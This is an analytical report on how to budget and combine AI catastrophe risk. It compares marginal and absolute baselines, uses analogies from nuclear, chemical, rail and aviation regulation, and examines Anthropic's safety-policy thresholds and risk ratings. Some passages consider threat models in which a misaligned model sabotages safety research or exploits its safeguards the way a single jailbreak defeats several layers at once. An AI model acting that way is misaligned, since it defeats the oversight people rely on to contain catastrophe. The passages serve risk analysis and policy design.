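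The misalignment entries add up to 2.00 or 1.96 points, both close to the true total of 1.98. The regulator can therefore add these entries under either baseline, at least while the risks are small and independent. But it should count the misuse uplift once for the whole industry, measured against a world without AI.

Adding the figures correctly also shows the industry's total risk, which no single company's budget does. Each of the ten developers could be well within a 1% limit on its own misalignment risk while the industry's combined risk was nearly 2%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers' frameworks tend to have them judge the acceptability of each risk separately, and often omit any method for combining risks or leave it implicit. Even a method for combining one model's risks would leave out the risks from other companies' models.

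### Risk creep

A developer that always compares each new model with its own previous one can cause risk creep by itself, and several developers can cause it together by comparing their models with each other's.

Suppose two developers, A and B, both follow the rule that a new model may add at most 0.10 points of misuse risk to what the best available model already gives attackers. They take turns to release something slightly better:

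| Release | Misuse risk afterwards | Increase over the best earlier model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 1.08% | 0.08 points | 0.08 points |
| B's first model | 1.16% | 0.08 points | 0.16 points |
| A's second model | 1.24% | 0.08 points | 0.24 points |
| B's second model | 1.32% | 0.08 points | 0.32 points |
| A's third model | 1.40% | 0.08 points | 0.40 points |

Every release complies with the rule, which would never stop the sequence. If the same limit were measured against a world without AI, only A's first model would pass.

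The rule also favors splitting a large increase in risk across several releases. A model that would have added 0.24 points breaks the rule if a developer releases it in one go, but passes if the developer releases two intermediate versions first. The LessWrong post that attacks marginal risk objects to this, and suggests limiting how fast a lone developer may increase risk instead of limiting the increase per release. Its author hadn't seen anyone propose such a limit. Several developers would have to share the limit, because if ten companies may each add one percentage point a month, the industry can add ten points a month.

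Risk can also build up when safeguards weaken, even if the models don't improve. Williams and colleagues describe a slow version, in which each company makes a small concession that looks reasonable in isolation, and a fast version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive. The least responsible company then effectively sets the standard for everyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticises Microsoft because the company's risk assessment takes into account the open-weight models already available, and so depends on how much risk other companies tolerate.

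In a budget that covers both misuse and misalignment, a rival's release can have the odd effect of making room for more misalignment risk. Suppose the developer has a limit of 0.50 points, measured against other developers' models, and is the first to release, so its entries are 0.30 for misuse and 0.20 for misalignment. A rival then publishes a model without safeguards that raises the misuse risk to 1.90%. The developer's misuse entry drops to zero, which frees 0.30 points. The developer could then replace its model with one that carries a 0.50% misalignment risk without exceeding the limit.

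Total risk would have risen from about 1.50% to 2.39%, even without counting misalignment risk from the rival's model. The rival would have caused two thirds of the increase and the developer one third. Measured against a world without AI, the developer's misuse entry would still be 0.30, and the riskier model would exceed the limit.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the cumulative risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The first recommendation would take very little effort, and without it outsiders can't tell whether a series of small increases is adding up.

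### The case for comparing with competitors

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for comparing with competitors if the aim of safeguards is to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, which nobody can now recall, and every serious attacker knows about it and can run it. The developer's own safeguards against misuse then don't reduce the misuse risk, but they still take money and engineering time and turn away some biologists with legitimate questions.

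A developer that divided its safety staff according to a no-AI budget would put most of them on misuse. If a perfect substitute were on the market, their work would achieve nothing. The same staff might halve the misalignment risk, which would remove 0.10 points from the total. A competitor baseline would give the developer a reason to move them to misalignment.

Fixed standards can also backfire. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they could handicap a developer whose rivals have less stringent safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep them up without industry-wide or international standards. If a careful developer loses its customers to a careless one, more people end up using the riskier model, and total risk could rise because of the careful developer's caution. (Companies obviously also have a commercial interest in this argument. Williams and colleagues note that no company's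 framework explicitly mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, and that a reputation for safety can be an advantage in itself.)

This reasoning has a partial precedent in biosecurity. Williams and colleagues say that researchers there occasionally argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

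The argument is sound when its premises are true. It applies only to misuse, since a rival's model does nothing to make this developer's model less likely to escape or sabotage research. And even for misuse, a developer would have to establish three things before relying on it:

1. The rival's model really is as dangerous.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Removing its own safeguards would leave total risk nearly unchanged.

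Developers find it hard to establish even whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Assessing a rival's model is harder, because the rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated and outside tests may not reveal every safeguard.

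Overestimating a rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards both make the developer's own uplift look smaller than it is. The developer can at least include its uncertainty in the figure. If it is only 70% sure that a perfect substitute exists, and its model without safeguards would add 0.30 points if there were no substitute, the misuse entry should be 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09 points.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as stringent as the industry's current standard, and share enough information about their safeguards to make the comparison possible. Sharing this information would help with the first two steps, but it wouldn't prevent risk creep, because the industry's standard can decline.

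### The LessWrong dispute

The post against marginal risk begins with an analogy. A laboratory doing dangerous virus research has such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. According to the post, this obviously doesn't become acceptable if another laboratory turns out to be equally careless.

Marginal risk doesn't excuse the laboratory from responsibility. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4% chance between them. The second therefore adds 10 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one, because its failures are a separate danger, like misalignment risk in the earlier table. The marginal-risk argument would work better as an excuse for a laboratory that published a virus recipe after another had already done so.

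The post then argues that counting only marginal risk doesn't justify AI developers' work either. There are three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so each one's marginal risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total chance of human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

The reader's reply, with its three developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, shows that the marginal figure can be far smaller than a third. The reply compares two developers with three, but the sequence is clearer from the start:

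| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

This is a misalignment risk, yet it shrinks with each additional developer, just as misuse uplift does. This follows from the reply's assumption that the first powerful system to arrive decides what happens to everyone. If that system is safe, it stops later systems from causing a catastrophe, and if it isn't, the later ones no longer matter. One system is enough to settle the outcome, just as one good model is enough for an attacker. The rule that each model adds nearly its whole misalignment risk holds when any of the systems could fail and each failure is unlikely, but not in a race with one decisive winner.

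The reply corrects the post's estimate but strengthens the post's larger complaint. Each of the three developers could call itself the third and truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. Their reports would add up to 8.64 points, while the chance of extinction would be 89.28%. A limit of 5 points of marginal risk would allow all three to continue.

Another reader objected that nobody really justifies working on advanced AI in this way. The post's author replied that he or she was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals think. The author seems to be right, since a company's safety policy can permit a release whether or not anyone at the company finds the reasoning persuasive.

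The author also remarked that when a single project is extremely risky, developers face a coordination problem like a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too. Safeguards against misuse can have the same structure. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and the misuse risk is 1.30% if at least one has no safeguards and 1.05% if both have them. If neither has safeguards, each developer compares itself with the other and correctly finds that adding them would not reduce the risk. If both have them, each correctly finds that removing its own would add 0.25 percentage points. Comparing with competitors therefore gives each developer a reason to keep safeguards that the whole industry already has, but no reason to be the first to introduce them.

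## How do other industries limit both total risk and added risk?

Nuclear regulators in the United States limit the risk that each change adds to a power plant, such as testing backup pumps less often. For all but the smallest increases in risk, they also check the plant's total risk. An AI developer that only compares each model with the one before has no limit on total risk, so small increases can add up, a problem known as risk creep.

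### Nuclear plants

Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges requests to change a nuclear plant's licensing basis. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the core. The plant's engineers calculate it from the chance of each sequence of events that could end in core damage, which they estimate from the failure rates of equipment and operators.

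The guide divides changes into three regions. The frequencies here are per million reactor-years:

| Increase from the change | Condition on the plant's total | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 (Region III) | Normally none | Considers the change |
| 1 to 10 (Region II) | Below 100 | Considers the change if the plant meets the condition |
| More than 10 (Region I) | Irrelevant | Would not normally consider the change |

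A change that clearly reduces the frequency passes on this measure. A change must also satisfy a second set of limits, each ten times lower, for large early releases of radioactive material.

Here are three requests with invented numbers:

| | Total before | Increase | Total after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 40 | 3 | 43 | Passes |
| Plant B | 120 | 3 | 123 | Fails because of the total |
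| Plant C | 20 | 15 | 35 | Fails because of the increase |

Plants A and B ask for the same change and get different answers. Plant C would still be the safest of the three after its change, but it would have added too much risk in one step. (Plant A also has to pass the release limits. If its change adds 0.2 to a total of 3, it does.)

NRC measures each increase from the plant's current risk, which includes all earlier changes. On its own, this would let risk creep up with each change, but the ceiling on the total prevents that. Plant A could make 19 changes of this size, bringing it to 97, but the twentieth would fail because it would bring the total to 100. Changes that add less than 1 could still add up to more than the ceiling allows, because NRC doesn't require a calculated total for them. It therefore asks companies to track the cumulative effect of their changes, and if a plant's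 total appears to be well above 100, it wants the company to look for ways to reduce the risk.

The NRC says the boundaries are approximate and reviews a request more closely as it approaches one. A change must also comply with existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, preserve safety margins and include a plan to monitor its effects. The NRC acknowledges that a more generous system is possible in theory, but it chose to allow only small increases because its estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

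The total in this system counts only accidents at one plant. A site without a reactor cannot have core damage, so the total is an attributed risk with a baseline of zero, like the example model's 0.20% for misalignment.

### Adding up a plant's hazards

A nuclear plant's total risk includes the risks from fires, floods, earthquakes and equipment failures, so its engineers, like an AI developer, have to add risks from different sources. The NRC accepts the sum as mathematically correct because the hazards are independent, and it specifies that the figures should be mean values.

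The choice of the mean matters for AI, where surveys usually report medians. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk from a threat is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 0.59%. With two such threats, the medians add up to 0.2%, but the expected total risk is the sum of the means, 1.18%. A developer that added medians would appear to meet a 1% limit that its expected risk exceeds.

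NRC also warns that the analysis of one hazard may be more conservative than that of another. Engineers usually analyse small contributors less carefully and tend to overstate them, which can distort comparisons between hazards. NRC still lets engineers add the results, but expects them to know which estimates are biased and in which direction. Anyone adding up an AI risk budget would need to know this too if the misuse team used worst-case assumptions and the misalignment team gave its best guess.

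### The safety goals

The ceiling of 100 comes from a policy that NRC adopted in 1986. NRC set two goals, both as a fraction of the risk that people already face:

- For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

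If about 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents every year, the first goal allows an extra 5 in 10 million. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the second allows an extra 2 in a million.

The policy is not a regulation, and a company can't easily calculate the cancer risk that a change to a pump would cause. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the cancer goal and the frequency of large early releases for the prompt-death goal. Koessler and colleagues advise AI companies to use capability thresholds as stand-ins in the same way.

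The safety goals limit added risk, but setting the limit requires an estimate of existing risk. Accident and cancer deaths are common enough to count, and their rates change slowly, so the limit doesn't jump from year to year. An AI developer's limit would be much less stable if it were set at 0.1% of the current risk of a mass-casualty attack. It would rise whenever another company released a dangerous model, unless the baseline excluded risk from AI.

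### The UK's upper and lower limits

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels of risk with a wide band between them. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, gives these levels for the yearly risk of death:

| | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

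A risk between the two levels is tolerable, but the law still requires the company to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements once a risk is below the lower level.

There is also a limit for very large accidents. The chance that accidents at one site kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and inspectors stop pressing for further reductions at 1 in 10 million. A developer with a 1% yearly limit on catastrophes that kill thousands would be allowing a probability 1,000 times as high as the 1-in-100,000 limit, for a worse event.

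The same threat can look acceptable under a limit on individual risk and far exceed a limit on catastrophes. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by 0.85 percentage points and expected deaths by 12,000 a year. Across 8 billion people, that is 1.5 deaths per million people per year, close to the level that ONR considers broadly acceptable. But 0.85 percentage points is 850 times the yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that ONR allows one site for accidents with 100 or more deaths. The comparison is rough, because Righetti's figure is for AI as a whole, but it shows why individual limits can't be used in a risk budget for catastrophes.

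These limits are under review. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version of the new principles. ONR (2026) plans a further update after a government panel reports on tolerable risk. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard.

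Fixed limits can also rise over time. Under the draft, inspectors would stop seeking improvements for people off site when their yearly radiation dose is below 0.1 millisieverts (mSv), up from 0.02. If each sievert adds about 5% to a person's chance of fatal cancer, the old dose corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million and the new one to 5 in a million. ONR argues that the new figure reflects realistic doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured.

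### Radiation on top of natural background

The US limits the radiation dose a member of the public can receive from a licensed operation to 1 mSv (0.1 rem) per year, excluding natural background. An average American receives about 3.1 mSv per year from radon, cosmic rays and other natural sources. If the limit included background, nearly everyone would exceed it even without any licensed operation, just as the 1% limit at the start of this report was used up before the developer released anything.

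Nobody can license or switch off most background radiation, and the dose from it varies from place to place by more than 1 mSv. Whether a plant met a limit on total dose would therefore depend more on where its neighbours live than on how the company runs it.

Regulators' model of radiation risk also supports separating the two. Under the linear no-threshold model, each extra millisievert adds the same cancer risk whatever dose a person has already received, so an inspector can limit the added dose without knowing the background. With the 5% figure, 1 mSv adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, on top of about 1 in 6,500 from a year of natural background. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC recently reaffirmed this model after finding that the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe.

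Misalignment risk behaves similarly to radiation risk, as long as it is small and the models fail independently. Misuse uplift depends on which models are already available, so a limit on it has to specify that background, while a radiation limit doesn't have to.

A person can live near several sources of radiation, so some authorities allow each source less than the full public limit of 1 mSv per year. The UK's former Health Protection Agency recommended that a new radioactive waste disposal facility expose members of the public to no more than 0.15 mSv per year, with a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for events that disturb the site. A person exposed to that maximum from six facilities would receive 0.9 mSv per year, still below the full limit. AI developers have no similar rule for dividing a limit among companies.

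### Does a limit remove the reason to go lower?

For about fifty years, US nuclear operators have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) as well as below the dose limits. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping the ALARA requirement. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) says the dose limits would stay the same, but Mondaq lists higher public dose thresholds among the proposed changes.

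NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonable. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), he argues that reactor designers can't tell when they have done enough. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

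Nieh's argument depends on a well-founded limit and a dose that is easy to measure. A badge can record a worker's radiation dose, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will sabotage safety research. If a developer estimates its risk at 0.5% and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, being below a 1% limit is weak evidence that it has done enough. The case for a duty to keep reducing risk is therefore stronger for AI than for radiation.

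### Added risk and extra risk

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have the same trouble with a large background. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to Texas Public Radio, and a regulator wants to know how much a chemical adds. The answer can take two forms. If P(0) is the lifetime chance of cancer without the chemical and P(d) is the chance at dose d, then

added risk = P(d) − P(0)

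extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)).

Suppose a dose raises the lifetime chance of cancer from 40% to 46%. The added risk is 6 percentage points. The extra risk is 6 / 60, or 10%, because a tenth of the 60% of people who would otherwise have stayed free of cancer now develop it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often starts from a cautious lower estimate of the dose that gives an extra risk of 10%, then draws a straight line down to zero extra risk at zero dose. If that estimate is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the line gives an extra risk of 1 in a million at 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram per day.

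When EPA cleans up polluted sites, it generally aims for an excess lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000, a resident's lifetime chance of cancer rises from 40% to 40.006%. No study of residents could detect that increase, so the regulator has to estimate it by extrapolating in a straight line from the effects of higher doses. Spread over a 70-year lifetime, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million per year.

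Added risk is the same subtraction as marginal risk. Extra risk is closer to the plain probability that developers report for misalignment. If a new danger strikes independently with probability q, then

P(d) = P(0) + (1 − P(0)) × q,

and solving for q gives the formula for extra risk. So when misalignment is independent of other dangers and has a baseline of zero, the developer's 0.20% is already the extra risk of catastrophe that it causes.

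This gives a developer an exact way to combine the two entries. In the example without other AI, misuse risk rises from 1.00% to 1.30%, so the added risk is 0.30 points and the extra risk is 0.30 / 0.99, or 0.303%. Combining 0.303% and 0.20% with the rule for independent probabilities gives 0.5024%. Multiplying by 0.99 converts this to an added risk of 0.4974 points, as in the earlier derivation.

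With a baseline of 1%, added risk and extra risk hardly differ, and a developer can use either if it labels the figure. They differ more when the baseline is high. In the LessWrong example, a third developer raises the chance of extinction from 86.4% to 89.28%. The added risk is only 2.88 percentage points, but the extra risk is 2.88 / 13.6, or about 21%, because the developer removes about a fifth of the remaining chance of survival. Anyone who thinks the world is already in great danger should ask developers to report extra risk, because added risk may be small only because little chance of survival remains.

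### Transport

French railway regulation uses a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service. Because the comparison is overall, a designer can offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. Suppose an old metro line has 3 deaths per billion journeys from collisions and 5 on platforms, and a new driverless line has 1 from collisions and 6 on platforms. The new line is worse on platforms but passes because its total is 7 deaths per billion journeys instead of 8.

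The rule allows no marginal risk, so a series of replacements can't gradually raise the risk per journey. The example AI model would fail it because it adds 0.10 percentage points of misuse risk and 0.05 of misalignment risk compared with the developer's previous model. To be at least as good overall without reducing its misuse risk, the new model would have to cut its misalignment risk from 0.20% to 0.05%.

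The principle has two weaknesses for AI. It needs a predecessor that society has already accepted, which the first model with a new dangerous capability doesn't have. It also compares rates, so the total number of deaths can still rise as more people use the system.

Aviation guidance for large passenger aircraft sets a fixed limit of about one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of any single catastrophic failure condition. Regulators derived this limit from a risk budget. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of it to failures of the aircraft's systems. They decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a budget of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. Then they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget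 equally among them.

Aviation began with an "at least as good" standard and turned it into a fixed absolute limit. Unlike a comparison with the latest competitor, this limit didn't loosen when one manufacturer built a worse aircraft. However, a limit per flight-hour doesn't cap the total number of accidents. At one in 10 million flight-hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours per year would average one such accident per year, and a fleet that flies 50 million hours would average five.

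### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice an AI risk budget could borrow is setting two limits, one that allows only a small increase in risk and one that caps the total. But it is hard to find a total that one company controls. No other company can raise the core damage frequency at Plant A, but a rival's release can raise the misuse risk that an AI developer faces. The NRC also reviews requests from every plant under one set of rules, whereas AI developers have mostly chosen their own baselines and judged the results themselves.

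These industries have better baselines, too. Cancer deaths, accident deaths and plane crashes happen often enough to count. Reactor core damage is rare, so engineers have to calculate its frequency, much as an AI developer would for a catastrophe, but they can use records of how often pumps and valves fail. The nearest equivalents for AI are laboratory trials with a few successes and the time a red team needs to find a jailbreak. Even with this data, NRC accepts that some contributions to risk, such as the effect of a company's organisation on safety, can't yet be calculated, and it keeps a margin partly for that reason.

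The largest difference between nuclear and AI risk is that AI safeguards can face an opponent searching for weaknesses. If three independent safeguards each miss 1% of faults, all three miss the same fault one time in a million, but an attacker who finds a single jailbreak that works on all three gets through every time. A misaligned model that understood its safeguards could do the same. The NRC does consider common causes that disable several safety systems at once, but in most of the calculation the cause isn't an opponent. The UK covers deliberate attacks in a separate set of security principles, so these safety principles offer no precedent for adding an attacker's uplift to the probability of an accident.

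ONR's treatment of short periods of high risk would be easier to adopt. A company may need to run a plant at higher risk for a while, for instance during repairs. ONR doesn't accept averaging the risk over a longer period as the only justification, and it warns inspectors to be cautious when a company keeps extending the deadline. Suppose a jailbreak raises an AI model's risk to a rate of 1.2% per year for one month. Averaged over twelve months, that adds only 0.1%, well within a 1% budget. Under ONR's approach, the developer would also have to explain why it kept the model running that month, what it did to contain the danger, and how it could withdraw the model if things got worse.

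## What do AI companies' frameworks and the law measure risk against?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, limits both an increase in risk and a plain probability in a single row of its safety recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that no group of users will become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It should also argue that its models are "unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". The second standard, on misalignment, doesn't need a baseline, while the first, on misuse, does because "more likely" is a comparison. Anthropic doesn't name one.

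### Anthropic's thresholds

The recommendations apply once a model reaches a capability threshold, and Anthropic measures each threshold against something different:

| Threat | What crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | None stated |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
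| Misalignment | The model could plausibly commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe | The odds without the sabotage |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | For the doubling, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much |

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups, without specifying a comparison. It added the 2023 baseline when it rewrote this threshold in May. Because the baseline date is fixed, a rival's release can't make a new model look less dangerous. But attackers in 2023 already had chatbots, so any help those chatbots gave them doesn't count as uplift.

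The rewrite also lowered how severe an event must be to count. In February, the threshold covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It now covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so a probability estimated for the old definition would leave out some of the events in the new one. thezvi worries that the new threshold depends only on whether a model can replace scarce experts, when a model could help a weapons programme in other ways.

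Anthropic has revised the automated-research threshold twice since February. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) then clarified that this means doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The July version also covers the case where other sources of progress have slowed. Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year and still does, but would now rise by only 6 without AI tools. AI makes progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold isn't crossed because the index would have to rise by 30 points a year, twice the old rate.

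Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That seems sensible for an early warning, but it would be the wrong rule for a budget entry. In this example, AI makes a difference of 9 points a year, yet a comparison with past progress shows no difference.

### A third meaning of "absolute"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic promises two assessments of each threat. The marginal assessment uses other models as the baseline, and the absolute assessment estimates the risk that would exist across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

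This absolute risk differs from both the total real-world risk and the risk attributed to Anthropic's models. In the running example, the model's attributed misalignment risk is 0.20%, but the industry-wide risk with ten identical models would be 1.98%. The industry-wide figure depends on how many developers the analyst assumes, and it doesn't account for the possibility that real developers are less careful than Anthropic.

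In the policy itself, Anthropic uses "absolute risk" differently, to mean the risk a threat still poses after Anthropic's own safeguards, which is closer to the 0.20%. Someone who reads that a developer's absolute misalignment risk is "low" can't tell whether "low" refers to the 0.20% or the 1.98%.

The industry-wide version is based on what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Its advantage is that every report then includes the danger that rivals share, which marginal figures can leave out.

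Anthropic has to defend a marginal argument in detail only if the industry-wide risk is high and it is relying on the argument to justify going ahead. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it alone.

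### The verdicts for each threat

None of the ratings has reached "high", so the conditions for this extra analysis have not been met. The policy requires an absolute assessment for every threat, so the single rating that Anthropic gives each one is best read as absolute:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reason for the August rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low | Recent cybersecurity incidents made Anthropic less certain |
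| Automated AI research | Very low | Low | Some of the best tests no longer distinguish between models |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change in rating |

Commentators disagree about the second row. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, says the rating stayed at "low" with less conviction, but the February report has "very low". Anthropic may have revised the February text in between. METR (2026), which reviewed that section, expected the public version to change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks a substantial speedup of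 research before AI can automate all of it.

Anthropic has a newer test for this threat, CoBench, in which models try to find the root causes of problems its staff have already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal model, Model 2, scores 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

The change in the third row came from a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that some traffic from contractors who give feedback on models carried an "internal use" flag, so the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on it from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in those chats. Anthropic's main worry is that there may be other gaps in its safeguards. It now thinks it should have rated the risk as "low" in February, when this gap was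 open and it didn't know. A developer that keeps a yearly budget would need to correct its past entry in the same way.

The marginal risk of each threat should also be at most low. One company can't add more than the risk that would exist if every company were like it, as long as its models don't make the others' more dangerous. How far below the absolute rating the marginal risk falls depends on the threat:

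- For known weapons, it could be close to zero if a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards.
- For novel weapons, it is probably closer to the absolute risk, because Anthropic may have the most capable models and attackers would have no equal substitute.
- For misalignment, it is close to the whole attributed risk.
- For automated research, it depends on how soon another developer would reach the same point.

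Outside opinion mostly supports the ratings. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

### The threat with numbers

Commentary on the August report gives probabilities for only one threat, novel weapons. According to thezvi, each well-resourced threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful developer has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon or releasing it by accident.

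For a single actor, multiplying the three factors gives a risk of 0.0005% to 0.2% per decade. Anthropic's estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result for about ten actors. Anthropic's range works out to 0.0005% to 0.2% per year. The high end would use up a fifth of a 1% yearly limit, and the low end would use almost none of it.

thezvi thinks the high end is still too low, even for a world without AI. He points out that large states have often attempted such programmes when they expected them to work, and that accidental releases have happened before. He also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much help AI provides.

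The 0.2% estimate is the total chance of a catastrophe, including from programmes that would succeed without AI, so it can't be entered as an uplift. If AI has raised the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, half of the 0.2% would exist without AI, and the misuse entry should be 0.1 percentage points.

### No combined rating

Anthropic's policy calls for an "overall risk assessment" after the assessments of individual threats. In the February report, the section on overall risk takes up less than a page and also weighs risks against benefits. The executive summary lists the four ratings, states that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models", and concludes that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test, without giving a combined rating. thezvi's long commentary on the August report doesn't mention a combined rating either.

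Several risks that are each low may not be low in total. If "low" meant 0.3% per year, four such threats would add up to about 1.2% and exceed a 1% limit, though each is well below it. That total would still leave out cyberattacks, which are not among Anthropic's main threats. thezvi finds this exclusion odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

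### Commitments that depend on competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic gave this up in February because a company that pauses alone might leave the lead to developers with weaker safeguards. An appendix now has three commitments that depend on the competition. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold:

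| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
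| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

For misuse, this follows the same logic as measuring uplift against other models. Once a careless rival has caught up, Anthropic's models provide less uplift, and delaying them brings less benefit.

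The missing row also covers misalignment risk, which doesn't shrink. The case for going ahead despite that risk has to rest on the good Anthropic could do by staying at the frontier.

Anthropic can also delay a model when it isn't required to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision.

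An AI-written news brief, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's models now count as highly capable, and the first two commitments could apply.

### Can a developer subtract its benefits?

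The February Risk Report claims benefits from choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making risk-reducing measures practical, and informing the world about AI. The August report's examples, as listed by thezvi, are that Anthropic delayed the wide release of Mythos Preview, supported some safety legislation, published information about its models' risks, and did research on alignment.

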